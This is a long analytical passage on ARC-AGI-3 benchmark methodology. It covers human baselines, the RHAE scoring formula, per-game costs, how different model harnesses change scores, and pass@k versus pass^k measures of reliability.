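If the question is whether a model could replace or assist ordinary people, the average person is the natural baseline, because failures are part of how people perform. An employer deciding whether to give a task to a person or a model has to allow for the chance that the person never finishes. The median completer better suits Chollet's question about learning efficiency, since we can only know how many actions someone needed to learn a game if they learned it. It is easy to confuse these comparisons, but a model could need more actions than the median completer on every level and still do better than most people by finishing every game.

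The expert baseline is hard to apply to unfamiliar games, because anyone who has trained on a game no longer finds it new. *ARC-AGI-3* comes closest with an estimate of the optimal playthrough, the fewest actions a player would need after fully understanding a game. The foundation compares this estimate with the best first-run playthrough, and the difference is roughly the number of actions used to explore. The optimal playthrough is useful for analysing a game, but it would be an unfair standard for any newcomer, human or AI. A better expert baseline would come from experienced puzzle players who meet a game for the first time. Nobody seems to have collected one for these games, and without it a claim that models outperform the best human players would be based only on the people who happened to come to a testing centre in San Francisco.

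When a model is compared with the best player in a group, the size of the group matters. On average, the best of ten randomly chosen players is ahead of about 91% of the population, and the best of 54 is ahead of about 98%. So the record for lp85, which 54 people played, is probably harder to beat than the record for a game that ten people played.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both scored 100% on the public games in the *Tycho* harness, so the official score can't separate them. With that caution, comparing them with the best human playthrough of each game is still informative. GPT-5.6 Sol equalled or beat that playthrough in 22 of the 25 games, and Opus 5 did so in all 25. Because the games are public and the developers used five of them to build the harness, the result is weak evidence about performance on new games. It does show that the games can be completed in far fewer actions than the official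 baseline, since Opus 5 used only 39% of the baseline's total.

Test conditions also affect the baseline. In the think-aloud study, Liu and colleagues told their online volunteers that a detailed commentary mattered more than speed, and that they would be paid for extra time. The 144 completed games took 136,876 actions, or about 950 per game. The official baseline for the same 25 games is about 685 actions per game, calculated from figures in *Tycho*. Part of the gap arises because slow players raise an average more than a median, and the volunteers' completed games may have been unevenly spread over the 25. But asking people to talk and take their time probably also led to more actions. The think-aloud study can't provide a second solve rate because it kept only completed games.

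### What a report on human baselines should contain

Other fields of AI testing have begun to set rules for reporting human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of participants in any human baseline, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. It also asks for the conditions of the human test, including the resources people had, and any differences from the model's test. If the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's score, the report should justify the choice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists a 2025 checklist devoted entirely to human baselines, the *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*.

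ARC Prize does well on most points of the STREAM standard. It describes the sessions, pay and time limits in detail, explains why it uses the median completer, and has released the playthroughs of the public games so others can check its claims. It says less about how it recruited participants, only that they were members of the general public, and it doesn't explain the conflicting head counts. It also claims that people and AI received identical information, which is true of the instructions but leaves out differences in tools and memory.

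The most important missing figure is a human average on the same measure as the model's score. A model scores zero for a level it fails, but a person who fails the same level is left out of the baseline. Scoring every participant with RHAE, including on the levels they fail, would make the scores comparable. OpenAI's 48% is such an average for the public games, at least approximately.

No such figure seems to exist for the 55 semi-private games on which Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%. Stanford's AIMS Lab notes in its *ARC-AGI-3* catalogue entry that ARC Prize publishes results for individual games only in the public set. The 48% doesn't apply directly to the private games, because the foundation made them harder for both people and AI. People probably leave more attempts unfinished in harder games, which would lower the average, so 48% is more likely too high than too low for the private set.

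If so, Astra outscored the average participant in both harnesses, even the one where it got 62.7%. The disagreement over harnesses would then be about whether the model also meets a higher standard, keeping up with the median completer on nearly every level. This is still an inference from one company's estimate on a different set of games. ARC Prize could settle it by publishing the average score of the people who played the semi-private games, which would reveal nothing about the games.

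## Scoring success, actions, time and cost

ARC Prize's score combines the number of actions a model takes with the share of each game it finishes. By that measure, Astra beats the median human completer. But Astra costs far more per game than a person does, and a test that gave both the same budget might well have a different winner.

### How ARC Prize computes RHAE

The calculation starts with a single level. Let $h_\ell$ be the human baseline for level $\ell$ and $a_\ell$ the number of actions the model took. An unfinished level scores zero, and a finished one scores

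$$S_\ell=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that matches the baseline gets 1, or 100%. If it takes twice as many actions, it gets a quarter of that.

Level scores are capped at 115%. The cap applies after the action ratio is squared, so a model reaches it by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* puts the cap inside the square, which would allow a level score of 1.15², or about 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give 115% as the maximum. *OPINE-World* (2026), which presents a system for playing these games, inferred a cap of 1.15 from the level scores on official scorecards. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) also describes the official scorer as capping the squared ratio.

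The level scores then go into a weighted average, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. If a model completes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, its score for the game is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell\,S_\ell}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

The first term limits the score to the weighted share of levels completed. RHAE is the average of $E$ over all games. The foundation took the idea from a robot navigation measure that gives more credit for reaching the destination by a more direct path.

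Suppose a game has five levels, and a model finishes all but the last:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.28 and the weights add up to 15, so the model scores 41.9%, although it completed 80% of the levels. Weighting the levels lowers the score from 80% to 66.7%, because the level the model missed is the most valuable one. Counting actions without squaring would lower it further to 50.7%, and squaring lowers it to 41.9%.

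Real games are longer than this. The public ones have six to ten levels, so the last level is worth 18% to 29% of a game's score.

### What the formula rewards and what it hides

ARC Prize squares the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions to penalise trial and error. Without the square, a model that took twice as many actions as the baseline would get half the credit, which the foundation considers too generous. Under the squared score, a model that takes five times as many actions gets 4%.

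When one number combines completion and efficiency, very different performances can get the same score. A model that completes half the games at the baseline's pace and makes no progress in the others scores 50%, and so does a model that finishes every level of every game with 41% more actions than the baseline. Anyone choosing between the two would want to see the completion rate separately.

As OpenAI points out, models are not told how they will be scored, so, like the human participants, they have no reason to save actions. A player who tries a few extra moves out of curiosity loses points despite never having been asked to limit moves.

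To save money, the foundation stops a model on any level where it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline. Human participants had no such limit. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the cutoff hardly affects scores, because a level finished that slowly is worth at most 4%. That is true of the level itself, but players have to finish levels in order, so a model stopped on one level also loses all the later ones. Suppose that in the game above, a model plays every level at the baseline's pace except the second, where it needs 110 actions to work out a rule. It would score 87% if allowed to continue, but the cutoff stops it after 100 actions and it scores 7%.

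The cap keeps one unusual level from dominating a game's score. If the baseline is 20 actions and a model finds a loophole that takes 2, the squared ratio would be 100, or 10,000%. Before April 2026 the cap was 100%, so a player who missed the baseline on one level scored below 100% for the game, however far they beat it on the others. The cap is now 115%, so good levels can make up for a weak one. In the five-level game, a model that reaches the cap on the first four levels can take up to 59 actions on the last, where the baseline is 50, and still score 100%. ARC Prize's explanation that a score of 100% means matching or beating the baseline on every level is therefore no longer strictly true. Efficiency still can't make up for an unsolved level, as Ning and colleagues note. The limit in the formula for $E$ prevents it.

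The cap also hides how far ahead a model is. When Anthropic's Fable 5 played the 25 public games in the *Schema* harness, it finished each one in fewer actions than the baseline and used 57% of the baseline's total. Its RHAE was 99.2%, and it got the maximum score in only 19 games. A model can save many actions over a whole game and still lose points for using too many on one or two levels, because the savings elsewhere stop counting at 115%.

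In a forum post about the benchmark, momom2 complained that the metric can't measure superhuman performance and is close to a binary test of whether a model matches the best human. The score alone can't show superhuman performance, but publishing the action counts as well easily fixes this. *VISTA* (2026), which presents another harness, reports total actions to separate runs with the same RHAE, and Ning and colleagues report scores without the cap. Calling the metric nearly binary is an overstatement, since a model that takes 20% more actions than the baseline still gets 69% for the level.

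Scores from before and after the April change are hard to compare. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the new baseline and cap to 14 April, when the foundation also released new versions of some public games. *Workspace Optimization* counts fifteen new versions, with baselines 11.3% higher in total. If every baseline in a game rises by 11.3% and a model plays exactly as before, its score rises by almost a quarter, for example from 40% to nearly 50%. The foundation's estimate that the scoring changes added only half a point dates from when frontier models scored close to zero. *OPINE-World* leaves two systems out of its main comparison because they played older versions of the games under the older cap.

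### Astra against the median completer

ARC Prize's direct comparison of action counts is the clearest evidence that Astra learns these games from less interaction than people do. At maximum reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is a median, so a typical person who finishes a level would beat it about half the time.

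The comparison again includes only human completers, and only the levels that Astra completed. The limit on levels would be serious for a weak model, which might finish only the easy ones. It probably matters little here, because the same configuration scored 98.6% on the semi-private games, which leaves room for only a handful of unfinished levels in 55 games. (The 99.9% came from a different run, two effort settings lower.) ARC Prize doesn't say whether the 96% covers only the semi-private games or also includes public ones.

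ARC Prize seems, from its wording, to have calculated the 51.7% by averaging the savings on each level, which gives a short level as much weight as a long one. Suppose a model takes 2 actions on a level where the baseline is 10, and 90 on a level where it is 100. Its average saving per level is 45%, but it has saved only 16% of the actions overall. If so, the 51.7% can't be compared directly with Fable 5's 43%, which is a saving on total actions.

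RHAE captures little of a lead this size. If Astra had used exactly 51.7% fewer actions on every level, the squared ratio would be 429%, but the cap would reduce it to 115%.

Before the launch, the foundation expected that models would need many more actions than people, even in the games the models solved. It now says the pattern is closer to all-or-nothing, with a model either failing to understand a game or playing it about as efficiently as a person. If that holds in general, differences in RHAE between frontier models mostly reflect how many levels they finish, and the action count affects scores less than its designers intended.

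### Thinking between moves

RHAE counts only moves in the game, so a model is not penalized for reasoning at length before each move or, if its harness allows, for writing a simulation of the game and trying out moves there. *Schema* describes a search in ls20 that expanded 2,496 positions in the model's own program and returned a 15-step plan without using any actions.

Whether this is fair depends on what the score is for. Chollet's formula counts experience against a learner and has no term for computation, so by his account a model that gets more out of each observation by thinking harder is the better learner. But *ARC-AGI-3* also lists time and computation among the resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly, and calls it an "opinionated decision" to represent all of them by the action count. The action count is a poor measure of time and computation, because a model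 can take fewer actions by using more of both. People can stop and think too, but the participants had a time limit and nothing to write on.

A test that counted time would also separate runs that RHAE treats as equal. Among games that Astra solved in both of ARC Prize's harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) with the Provider Adapter. Over all runs, the Provider Adapter was about 3.66 times as fast. Leaving these differences out of the score is reasonable for a puzzle that changes only when the player acts, but it would be a poor choice for a task like driving, where the situation changes while the driver thinks.

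### What a game costs

At the lowest session fee, a person's attempt at a game cost ARC Prize about $12.78 before bonuses. Astra's two headline runs, each covering the 55 semi-private games, cost $18,817 in the Provider Adapter harness and $26,098 in the Standard harness. That is about $342 and $475 per game, or 27 and 37 times the cost of a person's attempt.

People's attempts fail more often, however, so each one is worth less. At the 42% success rate on the public games, each solved game costs about $30 in session fees plus the $5 bonus. If we count only the attempts that the foundation counted, about six per person, the total is closer to $51. Astra's run at 99.9% solved nearly every game, so its cost per solved game is still about $342, seven to ten times as much.

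People's success rate on the semi-private games may differ, and ARC Prize's documents disagree about whether it is higher or lower. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the public set is easier than the semi-private set, but ARC Prize's testing policy says that it is harder. Results for models support the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored 2.3% and 0.8%. If the policy is still right about people, they are cheaper per solved game than this estimate suggests, and the average person may score above 48% on the semi-private set rather than below it.

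The two prices also cover different things. The fee paid to each participant covers an hour and a half of their time, but not the cost of recruiting them or running the centre. The model's cost is the retail price of its tokens, which the developer can change without changing the model. ARC Prize also offers a comparison based on energy, which estimates that a person's brain uses the equivalent of about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. The comparable figure for a model would be the cost of the electricity its servers use, which is only part of the retail price.

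More reasoning can cost less. In the Standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort was the cheapest of six, and the run with reasoning switched off was the most expensive, at $49,791, although it scored much lower. Presumably more reasoning lets a model work out a game in fewer moves, which means fewer requests to pay for.

### How a budget can reverse a ranking

If a tester allowed each side $100 per game, that would pay for six people to try it, including their bonuses, and in most games at least one of them would probably finish. The same $100 is less than a third of what Astra spends on an average game. With no limit on spending, Astra finishes nearly every game and uses fewer actions than the median person who finishes. People would therefore win the first test and Astra the second, although both tests give the two sides the same budget.

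The foundation's own testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs the foundation reported exceeded that, and the cheapest cost $17,332. If it had enforced the cap, the published scores would probably have been much lower.

The best-known reversal of this kind involves time. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation METR, compared AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents produced and tested ideas much faster, but the experts gained more from extra time. The ranking of these 2024 models against people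 is weak evidence about current models, but the study shows that the conclusion can depend on which time limit the tester chooses.

There was no reversal in a more recent comparison on MazeBench, an exploration game released in July 2026 with 256 connected rooms and 100 gems to collect. *Schema* reports that the top 50 human players on the leaderboard averaged 37.2 hours and 65,876 actions, and collected a median of 29 gems. Astra, in the Schema harness, collected 33 gems in 36 hours with 27,819 actions. It collected slightly more gems in a similar amount of time, and its lead was larger per action. Leaderboard players who chose to spend a working week on the game are a demanding comparison group, but this was only one run of the model.

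The action budget did affect the comparison between harnesses. After 10,000 actions, Astra had visited 95 rooms in both Schema and Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. Over the next 10,000, it visited another 38 rooms in Schema but only 18 in Codex.

Costs showed a similar pattern on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. On early levels, Astra cost more per level in Schema than in a basic harness, probably because it was building a program to represent the rules. From the ninth level to the fourteenth, it cost less in Schema. The average over all completed levels was $3.40 in Schema and $4.00 in the basic harness. Testers can avoid picking one budget by plotting progress against actions, hours and dollars, which would show where the curves for people and models cross.

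## How the harness changes the result

GPT-5.6 Sol has scored 13.3%, 38.3%, 62.3% and 96.7% on the same 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, and only the harness differed. The lowest score is far below that of the average human tester, which OpenAI put at 48%, while the highest nearly matches that of the median completer.

### One turn of a game

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to assemble a new prompt for every move. In ARC-AGI-3, the prompt contains the standing instructions, part of the game's history, and the current frame written out as characters. The model usually reasons privately before it replies. If the harness offers tools, such as a code interpreter, the model can use them before it chooses a move. The harness extracts the action from the reply, submits it to the game, and receives the next frame, or a series of frames if the move triggers an animation.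 It then stores some of what happened for the next request and drops the rest.

*ARC-AGI-3* counts only submitted actions, so two scores will look comparable even if one harness gave the model far more help than the other.

### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games even though it had beaten Pokémon FireRed. It found that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them.

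The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell that limit allows at most 42 frames. The human baseline for the public games averages about 94 actions per level, so even a model that needed no more actions than that would lose the first frames of an average level before finishing it.

OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games with two settings from its API. One keeps Sol's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, compaction, summarises old history when the conversation gets too long. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

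OpenAI's explanation is that Sol no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn, so it thought less before each move and kept to a coherent strategy. Compaction preserved what it had learned over long runs and kept it from constantly working with a nearly full context window, which slightly impairs performance. Training probably contributed too. OpenAI trains its models on conversations that retain their reasoning, so they have had little practice with a harness that deletes it.

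OpenAI tested its own model on public games and reported only the combined effect of the two settings. The experiment also doesn't establish that Sol is better than Opus 5, although the title of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* might suggest it does. Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the semi-private games, which were harder for Sol. If the two settings had also tripled Sol's score on those games, it would have been about 23%.

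### Scores in ARC Prize's two harnesses

ARC Prize's own harness, which the foundation now calls the Standard harness, produced the following scores on the semi-private games.

| Released or tested | Scores in ARC Prize's own harness (%) |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.37, GPT-5.4 0.26, Opus 4.6 0.25, Grok 4.20 0.00 |
| April | GPT-5.5 0.43, Opus 4.7 0.18 |
| May | Opus 4.8 1.5 |
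| July | Opus 5 30.2, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8, GPT-5.6 Terra 0.8, GPT-5.6 Luna 0.2 |
| August | Grok 4.6 2.1 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra 62.7 |

The March figures come from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the foundation later revised the best of them to 0.50%. The April figures come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and *Schema* collects most of the later ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 is missing because it has only a public score, of about 20%.

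Test conditions changed slightly when ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8. It rewrote the official prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, because GPT and Gemini models had responded to the old prompt differently from the others. It did not retest six earlier models. But the new prompt can hardly explain a rise from below 1% to 62.7%, and most of that rise came after the change. Sol, Opus 5 and Astra appeared within two months of each other. So most of the progress in this table seems to come from the models.

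In September, ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies, in both of its harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
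| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels because each is the best of six runs in its harness. TNW reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort. The choice of effort level makes little difference here, because all six Provider Adapter scores lie within two games of each other, and one game of 55 is worth 1.8 points. At equal effort, the harnesses differ by at least 35.9 points.

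Reasoning effort matters a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. This is probably because a model in the Standard harness doesn't have its earlier reasoning, so it has to rebuild its understanding of the game on each turn, and more thinking helps it do so. In the Provider Adapter, the model keeps its earlier reasoning and has much less to rebuild.

Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. One guess is that a model with no private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, where the harness lets it keep notes. At low effort, some of that work would move into private reasoning, which the harness discards. Chance may also play a part, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. A second pair of runs might narrow the gap or even reverse it.

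The bottom row also helps separate the effects of the two settings that OpenAI changed together. With reasoning switched off, there should be no private reasoning to preserve, but the Provider Adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain must come from something else, and the obvious candidate is how long histories are handled. This is only an inference from one row, and it may not hold for Sol. ARC Prize could check it by switching compaction on and off while keeping everything else the same.

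OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% in its launch table. In a footnote, OpenAI says that Astra ran in the company's own harness with two changed settings that "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but it doesn't mention there that the other two scores came from a different harness. In the Standard harness, Astra still leads Sol by 54.9 points and Opus 5 by 32.5.

Newer models have since caught up with Astra's higher score. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to 20 November 2026, contains these entries:

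| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | GPT-6 (Astra) | 99.95 |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37 |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (Astra) | 100.00 |

The list does not name the harness for any entry. Astra's 99.95% is evidently the Provider Adapter result, while the same column shows Standard scores for Sol and Opus 5. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that its results use "either" harness, but the foundation promises in its testing policy to label each one clearly.

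The new scores are hard to interpret because they aren't labelled by harness. If they come from the Provider Adapter, Google and Anthropic have matched OpenAI's September result using their own memory features. If they come from the Standard harness, the models have also overcome the handicap that lowered Astra's score by more than a third, which would be bigger news. In either case, weaker models remain far behind. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solves 78.1% of ARC-AGI-2 but scores 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3.

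### Memory, tools and borrowed knowledge

The model plays without tools in both of ARC Prize's harnesses. Other developers' harnesses give the model much more support, and Sol's results on the public games show how much this can raise scores.

| Harness | What it gives the model | Sol's score (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's own | recent history and brief notes | 13.3 | ARC Prize |
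| OpenAI's API settings | retained reasoning and summaries of old history | 38.3 | OpenAI |
| Codex | lasting notes and the ability to run code | 62.3 | *Schema* |
| Schema | a procedure for building and testing a simulation of the game | 96.7 | *Schema* |

Only the first of these scores is official. Harness developers can study the public games for as long as they like, which may have raised the scores at the bottom of the table.

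Codex is a general product for programmers and wasn't designed for puzzle games. Schema adds a method in which the model writes a program that predicts the next frame from the current one and a proposed action. The harness replays all recorded moves through this program and reports every wrong prediction, and the model revises the program until its predictions match the record. The model can then search for a solution inside the program without using up actions. When the model commits to a plan, the harness carries it out one move at a time and drops the rest as soon as a prediction fails.

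*Schema* also tests what each part of the harness contributes, using Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines. The full harness scored 72.9%. The score fell to 62.3% without the replay check, 59.2% without the search, and 58.8% with prose notes in place of the program. Removing the check on each move lowered it most, to 52.4%. In one level of ls20, each refueling station works only once. Without the check on each move, the model treated the stations as reusable, kept going for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy at an empty station.

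None of this gives the model the rules of any game. But people chose the method, and it suits games with fixed rules that a short program can capture. Whether a win with the harness counts as the model's own achievement depends partly on definition. The harness also helps outside ARC-AGI-3. On 21 public games of DiG-bench, the collection of text games with hidden rules, Astra at medium effort won 11 games in a basic harness and 19 in Schema. At maximum effort it won 19 in the basic harness and 21 in Schema, so the method added less when the model thought harder.

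Stronger models may also come up with such methods themselves. ARC Prize tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that keeps a complete record of the game and lets the model search it by writing code. Astra wrote its own board readers, game simulations and planners. For tu93 it also wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened, similar to the check that Schema's designers built in. Even in ARC Prize's own harness, where it couldn't run code, Astra devised a shorthand for its notes. One plan in the game s5i5 reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for coloured mechanisms. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize expects the best ideas from harnesses to end up inside models, as happened with prompting a model to reason step by step.

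The Duke University harness helped more narrowly. It raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew, but the model still scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder concludes that difficulty seeing the board or sending moves did not hold the model back. That seems right for the first game, but two games are not much evidence about the other 133.

But part of the Duke design does carry over to other games. ARC Prize (2026) gave the first milestone prize in its yearly competition to The Duck, a similar design by Tufa Labs. In it, a small open model receives the game state as Python variables and plays by writing and running code. The competition uses private games, so Tufa Labs could not prepare for each one. Playing through code is a general technique, unlike a strategy written for a known game, which is the kind of task-specific help that produces overfitting.

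However, general tools are of little use to a model that can't exploit them. In May 2026 the foundation adapted OpenClaw, a general agent harness, and allowed it memory and code execution. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* reports a score of 5.2% on the public games. Two weeks later, Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on those games in the official harness, without running any code. By *Schema*'s own count, Opus 4.8 reached 45.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programmers, and 86.1% in Schema. The details of a harness matter, so a list of features such as memory and code execution is a poor guide to how much it will help a model.

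Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness in which the model rates its confidence in everything it stores in memory about a game, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for something it has confirmed repeatedly. The ratings are meant to stop an early mistake from dominating later decisions. Karten ran the harness once on each public game, without picking the best attempts.

A harness can also let an agent remember earlier attempts at a game, which makes its score harder to compare with people's. In *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, from the software company Agno, an agent can play "cold", without prior knowledge, or "warm", with what it learned in previous runs. Sol scored 100% in a warm run, taking 7,189 actions to complete all 183 levels. That is about 42% of the human baseline's total, but the human players were seeing the games for the first time. Agno explains this openly, but it obtains an official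 scorecard by replaying finished runs through ARC Prize's server, so the scorecard includes only an efficient final playthrough and not the learning that came before it.

ARC Prize requires submissions to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* to be general-purpose and reproducible, but it doesn't usually verify the ARC-AGI-3 scores there. Readers who find a high score for a new harness should therefore check whether the games were public, who did the scoring, and whether the system had played them before.

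### A shared interface or the product's own settings

Despite their dispute over Sol, neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI wants to count help designed for particular games. According to The Decoder, Chollet considered it fair to use general API settings that are open to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. Both settings that OpenAI changed are general API settings.

People disagree over what a test should hold constant. ARC Prize wants every model to face the same minimal interface, so that differences in score come from the models and not from the skill of the people who built the software around them. A bare harness also exposes weaknesses that a good product would hide. For example, a model that can't tell what is worth writing down has a real shortcoming, even if its maker can compensate for it.

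OpenAI replies that its models never work this way in practice. ChatGPT and Codex retain reasoning and summarise long conversations, and OpenAI recommends the same settings to its API customers. On this view, a test without these settings measures a system that nobody should be using. OpenAI also says it traced earlier low scores on another public benchmark to the same cause.

An identical interface can handicap some models more than others, which is a problem for ARC Prize's position. A model trained to rely on private reasoning loses more when the harness deletes that reasoning than a model that usually writes its reasoning in the reply. ARC Prize encountered a version of this problem when GPT and Gemini models responded differently to its first prompt. The Decoder also reports a dispute about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's models, one that lacked features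 Anthropic's interface already had. If it had, the July comparison between Sol and Opus 5 was less equal than the shared harness made it appear.

OpenAI's position has the opposite weakness, because if each company brings its own memory features, the test compares products rather than models, and a higher score may come from a better summariser. Testers also can't inspect everything the Provider Adapter preserves, because the model's reasoning is hidden from them. OpenAI has an interest in using the settings that make its models look best, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

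TNW objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, but only the model is on sale. This seems too strict, since TNW grants that any developer can switch on the same features. A customer who does so gets the system that ARC Prize tested. Someone who connects Astra to older software that drops its reasoning may get a system closer to the one that scored 62.7%.

Since September, ARC Prize's policy has been to report scores from both harnesses. For a single model, this is better than reporting either score alone because the difference between them is also informative. An average would be hard to interpret because no one uses a system halfway between the two harnesses.

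### Matching the conditions of the human players

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree mostly about how to compare models with each other, but comparing a model with people requires a harness that puts it in roughly the position the human participants were in. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize aims to use the same procedure for all test-takers, "whether AI or human", so that nobody benefits from extra information, context or strategy.

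The participants in San Francisco could remember why they had pressed a key two minutes earlier, what they suspected about the green shape, and which idea they had already given up. But their memory was incomplete, and they had no scratch pad, code interpreter or recording of earlier screens.

A person working under the same conditions as a model in the harness that OpenAI examined would lose their memory after every key press. They would have only about forty recent screens and their own short notes to work from. Most people would probably do much worse this way, at least until they learned to write good notes. But the harness also gives the model exact copies of recent screens and a place to write, which the human participants lacked.

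The Provider Adapter comes closer to the conditions people play under. The model keeps its earlier reasoning, and its older history is condensed into a summary, which is loosely similar to how people forget. The model still has the advantage of a more exact record, because a person can't look up where a block stood nine moves ago. There is no clean way to remove this advantage, since a model that receives only the current frame would have less information than a person does.

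PRO-LONG and Schema differ most from the conditions under which people were tested. A matching human test would recruit people who could write a maze solver in a few minutes, and give each of them a laptop and a searchable recording of the game. ARC Prize rightly describes the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The same description applies to Opus 5's results in the Tycho harness against human players. A programmer with a computer would be a more suitable opponent there than a member of the public with nothing to write on.

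The Provider Adapter score therefore seems better for the narrower question of whether Astra learns these games from fewer actions than people do. The Standard score measures how well the model performs when it can remember only what it writes down, and people were never tested under that constraint.

ARC Prize could invite new participants and give half of them pen and paper, which would show how much the lack of a scratch pad held back the original group. At the foundation's rate of about $12.78 per attempt, having ten people play each of the 55 semi-private games would cost about $7,000 before bonuses, less than half the price of Astra's cheapest run.

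## Why an average success rate can hide unreliability

ARC Prize ran Astra through the 55 semi-private games once at each setting, so we don't know how much its scores would change if it replayed them in the same harness. Two systems can have the same average over many games and still behave very differently on a second try.

Suppose two systems attempt the same ten tasks. An erratic system succeeds on every task with probability 0.8. A patchy system always solves eight of the tasks and never solves the other two. Both average 80%, but two measures tell them apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k tries succeed. If $p_t$ is the chance of success on each independent try at task $t$, then over $T$ tasks

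$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right],\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}$$

| System | One try | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| Patchy | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Which system is more useful depends on whether anyone can check the result. A programmer with a good automatic test can run the erratic system four times and keep a program that passes. An airline can't simply retry after refunding the wrong passenger, so it would do better with the patchy system, if it can find out which two tasks to give to someone else.

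For a given average, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same chance of success, and highest when each task either always works or never does. An average of 80% therefore allows a pass^4 anywhere from 41% to 80%, but an average of 99% allows only 96% to 99%. Similar reasoning applies near the top of the RHAE scale, although RHAE isn't a success rate. Astra's scores in the Provider Adapter leave little room for unreliability, and its six runs there all scored 96.7% or higher, though they used different effort levels. Its 62.7% in the Standard harness is much less informative, because if that were a success rate, pass^4 could be anywhere from 15% to 63%.

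Testers can reset a model and give it the same game as new as often as their budget allows, but a person can encounter a game for the first time only once. Testers therefore can't measure pass^k for one person on a novel game and have to use several people instead. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games resembles pass@k but is stricter, since it means that at least two members of each panel succeeded. The human figure comparable to a model's single run is 42%, the share of attempts on the public games that succeeded.

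### Measuring consistency in agents

Programmers were already using pass@k when *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for customer service. In its test, an AI agent handles requests for a simulated shop or airline while another language model plays the customer. The agent can look up orders, change bookings and issue refunds, but must follow a written policy. It succeeds only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and it has given the customer all the necessary information.

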